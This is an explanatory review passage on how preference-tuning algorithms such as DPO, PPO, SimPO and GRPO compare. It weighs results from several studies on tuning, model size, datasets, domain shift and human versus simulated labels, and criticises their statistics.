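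Even a paper that matches the models and data may not tune every method equally. In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models with their new method, MixDPO, but for most rival methods they used models already released by SimPO's developers. Those models had similar starting points and were trained on the same dataset, though other people had chosen their settings for another paper.

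Unequal tuning can decide which algorithm wins a comparison. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) added a strength setting like DPO's β to the ASFT method, which had none. Tuning it raised ASFT's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts by 43 points. After tuning, the best and worst of the eight methods were only about five points apart.

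The starting model matters too. Most methods begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate good answers. ORPO was designed to work without a separate SFT step, and used that way it had an AlpacaEval 2 win rate of 14.8%. When Gorbatovski and colleagues did SFT first, ORPO's win rate was 24.1%, about the same as DPO's 23.4%. Comparing the two methods as originally published would have shown DPO ahead by nearly nine points, mostly because of the extra step.

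Careful tuning takes a lot of compute. Gorbatovski and colleagues used 651 GPU-days (about 15,600 GPU-hours), over 60 times the 235 GPU-hours Li used for about 240 training runs with mostly fixed settings.

### PPO against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues reported in 2023 that DPO matched or beat PPO at summarising and dialogue and was much simpler to run. In 2024, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, by Xu, Fu and colleagues, found well-tuned PPO ahead in every test, including competitive programming. *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, by Ivison, Wang and colleagues, found a smaller lead for PPO that year, of up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general domains. Better preference data made a larger difference, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points.

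PPO probably leads partly because it learns from answers that the model generates during training. Standard DPO learns only from a fixed set of labelled pairs, often written by other models. Suppose a model gives one of three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 40%, 40% and 20%, and a labeller prefers the first to the second. DPO's loss falls if the probabilities become 20%, 0.1% and 79.9%, because the preferred answer is now 200 times as likely as the rejected one. But the model now usually gives the third answer, which nobody has judged.

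PPO would sample that third answer often, and would make it less likely if the reward model gave it a low score. PPO's own weakness is that this only helps if the reward model accurately scores answers unlike those it was trained on.

DPO can also use fresh answers if people or a reward model label new pairs during training. Standard DPO and PPO differ in both their loss and the source of their answers. PPO often gets extra prompts too, since it doesn't need labels for them. If PPO wins a comparison, the whole procedure worked better, but its loss may not be the reason.

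### Eight direct methods with equal tuning

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared DPO with seven other methods that learn directly from labelled pairs. In each test, the methods started from the same SFT model, and the researchers usually tried at least six strength settings and several learning rates for each method.

The difference that mattered most was whether a method's loss is pairwise or pointwise. A pairwise loss, like DPO's, depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. ASFT's loss, for example, is

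$$L_{\text{pointwise}} = -\log \sigma(s_w) - \log \sigma(-s_l)$$

where $s_w$ is the score of the preferred answer and $s_l$ that of the rejected one. If the scores are 5 and 3, the pairwise loss is only 0.13, because the order is right and the gap is comfortable. The pointwise loss is 3.06, because the rejected answer still has a high score. Shifting the scores to 1 and −1 leaves the pairwise loss unchanged but cuts the pointwise loss to 0.63.

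Methods that calculate scores by comparison with the starting model, such as DPO, did not consistently do better or worse than methods that use the odds of giving the answer, such as ORPO.

| Method | Loss | Reddit summaries, Llama 3B | Arena-Hard, Llama 8B | Mathematics, Qwen 7B | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 19.0% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 32.3% |
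| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 21.5% | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 17.3% | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 15.1% | 28.6% | 30.8% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 15.2% | 29.4% | 31.0% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 13.5% | 29.0% | 30.8% |

The first two columns of results are win rates from model judges, and the last two are average scores on six sets of problems with checkable answers. On Arena-Hard and with the larger Qwen model, every pairwise method beat every pointwise one, as also happened with a third model, Mistral 7B. There are 70 ways to choose four methods from eight, so the four pairwise methods would take the top four places by luck 1.4% of the time.

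No pairwise method was consistently best. ORPO did best overall with Llama 8B, while SimPO and IPO each led one benchmark with Mistral. DPO came first on mathematics with both Qwen models, though it was practically tied with ORPO on the larger one.

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods waste some of a model's capacity on raising or lowering both answers' scores together, which doesn't change which answer scores higher. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither kind of method does well, so the methods should differ mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty. The results fit this explanation, but the researchers classified the tasks by difficulty after seeing those results.

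### Does the order hold as models grow?

Li compared algorithms on four sizes of Qwen 2.5 Instruct, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The main test was GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The models generated the preference pairs from GSM8K's training problems, without human preference labels, while SFT used the dataset's reference solutions.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved, counting only answers in the required format. In the last column, the answer can appear anywhere in the text. KTO learns from answers individually marked good or bad. SGRPO is a version of GRPO, a relative of PPO in which the model writes several new answers to each prompt and is rewarded for those that score above the group's average.

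| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | – |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – | – |

SimPO ranked last at the three smaller sizes and first at 7 billion parameters, while SFT fell from best to worst among the methods that don't use fresh answers. Li calls this a complete inversion driven by size. The 7B models used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, but LoRA made little difference when Li tested it at 3B.

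The ranking at 7B depends heavily on the marking rule, and SimPO drops from first to fourth under flexible marking. Flexible marking is also flawed, because it takes the last number in the answer, which may come after the solution. If each method gets the higher of its two scores, SimPO still leads DPO, but by less than a point (11 problems). Each 7B score also effectively comes from a single run.

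At 3B, even whether training helped depends on the marking rule. Under flexible marking, the starting model solved 62.9% of the problems, compared with 44.3% after SFT and 42.9% after DPO. Under strict marking, both SFT and DPO seemed to improve the model.

SimPO's poor results on small models may also be due to its settings. Its loss trains the model to give the preferred answer a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one, by a minimum gap. With Li's settings (β = 0.1 and a margin of 0.5), a typical token in the preferred answer must be about 150 times as probable as one in the rejected answer to reach that gap. With Gorbatovski and colleagues' best settings for Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics (β = 20 and a margin of 16), it must be only about 2.2 times as probable.

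With those tuned settings, DPO solved 83.0% of GSM8K at 7B and SimPO solved 78.9%, the opposite of Li's order, even though both studies used the same model family, size and test. Tuning may not be the only reason, because the studies also differed in their starting models, training data and sampling.

### Is the loss worth only one point?

Li ranks the choices a developer makes by their effect on the score: about 50 points for model size, 10 for the broad type of training, 9 for using fresh answers, and 1 for the choice of loss. Most of the 50-point gap existed before this training began, when the smallest model scored 19.6% and the largest 75.8%. The 9 points for fresh answers are SGRPO's lead over DPO at 1.5B parameters. SGRPO led SFT by under 4 points at that size. At 0.5B, it scored slightly lower than both DPO and SFT while taking over 40 times as long on twice as many GPUs.

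The one-point figure for the loss comes from a separate experiment with DPO and 19 alternatives, each run five times at 1.5B parameters. The alternatives ranged from 4.1 points better than DPO to 11.5 points worse. Li tested each difference at a threshold of p < 0.0026 to correct for the 19 comparisons. Only SimPO, the worst performer, differed significantly from DPO.

This doesn't show that the other losses are equivalent. Li says the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting differences of one point, but even ORPO's lead of 4.1 points missed the threshold. Scores varied by about two points between runs, so the experiment could reliably detect only true differences of roughly seven points or more. Twelve of the 20 methods also finished training with exactly the same loss in all five runs, so it's unclear how independent those runs were.

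Li traced a similar problem in the main comparison to a software fault that fed the data to every run in the same order. Repeated runs therefore produced identical models, which made the results seem perfectly stable. After Li fixed the fault, SimPO's score at 1.5B fell from 43.4 to an average of 38.7, and DPO's fell from 51.2 to 49.1. The ranking of the methods stayed the same.

The differences nearly vanished on other tests. At 1.5B parameters, the scores of five methods spanned 19 points on GSM8K but only half a point on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. Li describes the order as inverted on MATH, but half a point is within the margin of error, so we can't rank the methods from those scores.

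### Changing the dataset instead of the algorithm

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, trained eight models with DPO on each of five public preference datasets, keeping the training settings the same. These are the average scores on 14 benchmarks for two of the models:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
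| ORPO (a dataset with the same name as the algorithm) | 52.1 | 58.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 58.4 |
| HelpSteer | 50.4 | 57.0 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 58.1 |
| UltraMix, selected from all five | 56.0 | 62.1 |

Among the five original datasets, TuluDPO was the best for all eight models, a more stable result than any of the algorithm rankings. Its lead may partly reflect its size, since it is by far the largest general dataset, with about 270,000 pairs versus UltraFeedback's 61,000.

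Some large trade-offs don't show up in the averages. Code-Preference-Pairs raised Llama's score on a programming test from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered its score on a test of science questions from 55.0 to 45.1.

UltraMix came first for every model, and it has 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO. But the researchers built it in three rounds, adding data after seeing where earlier versions did badly on the same benchmarks. The first version, built before these additions, beat TuluDPO on six of the eight models, by less than a point each time.

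The study doesn't test whether the labeller matters, because the datasets differ in their prompts and answers as well as their labels. HelpSteer, which was labelled by people, did poorly, but it is also small, and a model judge rated 35% of its prompts as average or worse.

### Training on one task and testing on another

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested whether the order holds when a model moves to a new kind of text. In one experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on summaries of Reddit posts with human preference labels, and tested it on both Reddit posts and news articles. A model judge compared its summaries with human-written ones:

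| Method | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 59.6% | 36.1% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% |
| ORPO | 61.0% | 35.3% |
| PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% |

PPO went from last place on Reddit posts to first on news, and DPO's large lead disappeared. DPO's win rate fell by 32 points between the two tasks while GRPO's fell by only 4, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that GRPO avoids specialising too much. However, GRPO lost less mainly because it had gained less on Reddit posts, and the two were practically level on news. DPO is therefore still the better choice for a developer who needs both kinds of summary.

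Training data from the new domain helped more than any change of algorithm. The researchers made synthetic preference pairs by having a larger model summarise news articles and marking its summary as better than the original one. With these pairs, SFT, DPO, KTO, ORPO and GRPO all had win rates between 78% and 84% on news, and SFT alone did best.

Part of that gain may come from the test itself. The artificial pairs train the model to write in the larger model's style rather than that of the human summaries, and the judge then compares the trained model's summaries with the human ones. If the judge favors the larger model's style, the score will rise even if readers wouldn't notice an improvement. Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge against people only on a question-answering task. They also found that the model's summaries became repetitive, with about 10% following a stock pattern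 starting with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the human ones.

The best method also varied by task. Another model, OLMo 3 7B, was trained on cybercrime without SFT, then tested on requests involving violence. It responded safely 76% of the time when trained with KTO and 58% with DPO.

### Does the order survive a change of labeller?

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, ran the same algorithms on human and simulated labels and compared the resulting rankings. LLaMA 7B, after SFT on 10,000 examples, wrote pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowd workers who had passed a qualification test labelled these pairs, as did 13 simulated labellers, which were OpenAI language models with various prompts. The researchers flipped 25% of the simulated labels to imitate human inconsistency.

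The trained models then answered 805 new instructions, and judges compared their answers with an older OpenAI model's. People judged the models trained on human labels. The simulated labellers, without the flips, judged the models trained on simulated labels.

| Method | Win rate, simulated labels and judges | Win rate, human labels and judges |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
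| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Imitating preferred answers | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Starting model | 36.7% | 44.3% |

Expert iteration uses a reward model to pick the best of many answers, then trains the model to imitate them.

The four algorithms with results in both columns rank in the same order in each. Dubois and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.98 between the columns, but that figure includes models they did not train, such as GPT-4. Without those models, the correlation is 0.94, based on six models, two of which did not learn from preferences.

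The sizes of the improvements were less consistent. Expert iteration beat the starting model by 5 points in the simulation but by only 1.4 points with people, which is within the margin of error. Imitating the preferred answers made no difference in the simulation but lowered the win rate by 6 points with people. Someone relying on the simulation would correctly choose PPO, but would also think that expert iteration helps and that imitating the preferred answers does no harm.

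The choice of methods also favoured agreement between the simulated and human results. Two other algorithms did badly in development, so the researchers dropped them before the human tests. The experiment therefore couldn't reveal a method that fails with simulated labels but works with human ones.

Changing the labellers and judges together makes the result look even better. When people judged the PPO model trained on simulated labels, its win rate was 43%, no better than the starting model's 44%, although it had improved by 10 points under the simulated judges. The two rankings may match partly because both people and simulated labellers preferred longer answers, and PPO made answers much longer.

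Another test suggests that the order can depend on the labeller. Dubois and colleagues replaced the 13 noisy labellers with a single GPT-4 prompt. It agreed with the human majority about as often as another person did (65% compared with 66%). When this prompt also judged the results, choosing the best of 1,024 answers did much better than PPO, whereas PPO was ahead in the human results.

The researchers think this happened because GPT-4's labels rarely contradicted each other, so the reward model learned its preferences more accurately and could pick from 1,024 answers without choosing a bad one it had scored too highly. Human labels vary more, so a reward model trained on them makes more errors, and a search over that many answers is more likely to turn up a bad one with a high score. As with model judges, a high agreement rate doesn't guarantee the right ranking of algorithms.

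Nobody seems to have repeated the full experiment with newer models or with the many variants of DPO. Karouzos and colleagues ran a small, partial test. When they replaced the human-labeled pairs for Reddit posts with pairs in which a larger model's summary was always marked as preferred, DPO still beat SFT, but its lead on Reddit posts shrank from 30 points to 18. The preferred answers changed along with the labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels either.

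Gorbatovski and colleagues' results raise the same question. They found no clear advantage for pairwise methods on Reddit summaries, their only task with human preference labels. They attribute this to the task being easy. Another possible explanation is that pairwise methods do better on labels from a language model, like those in UltraFeedback, than on labels from people.
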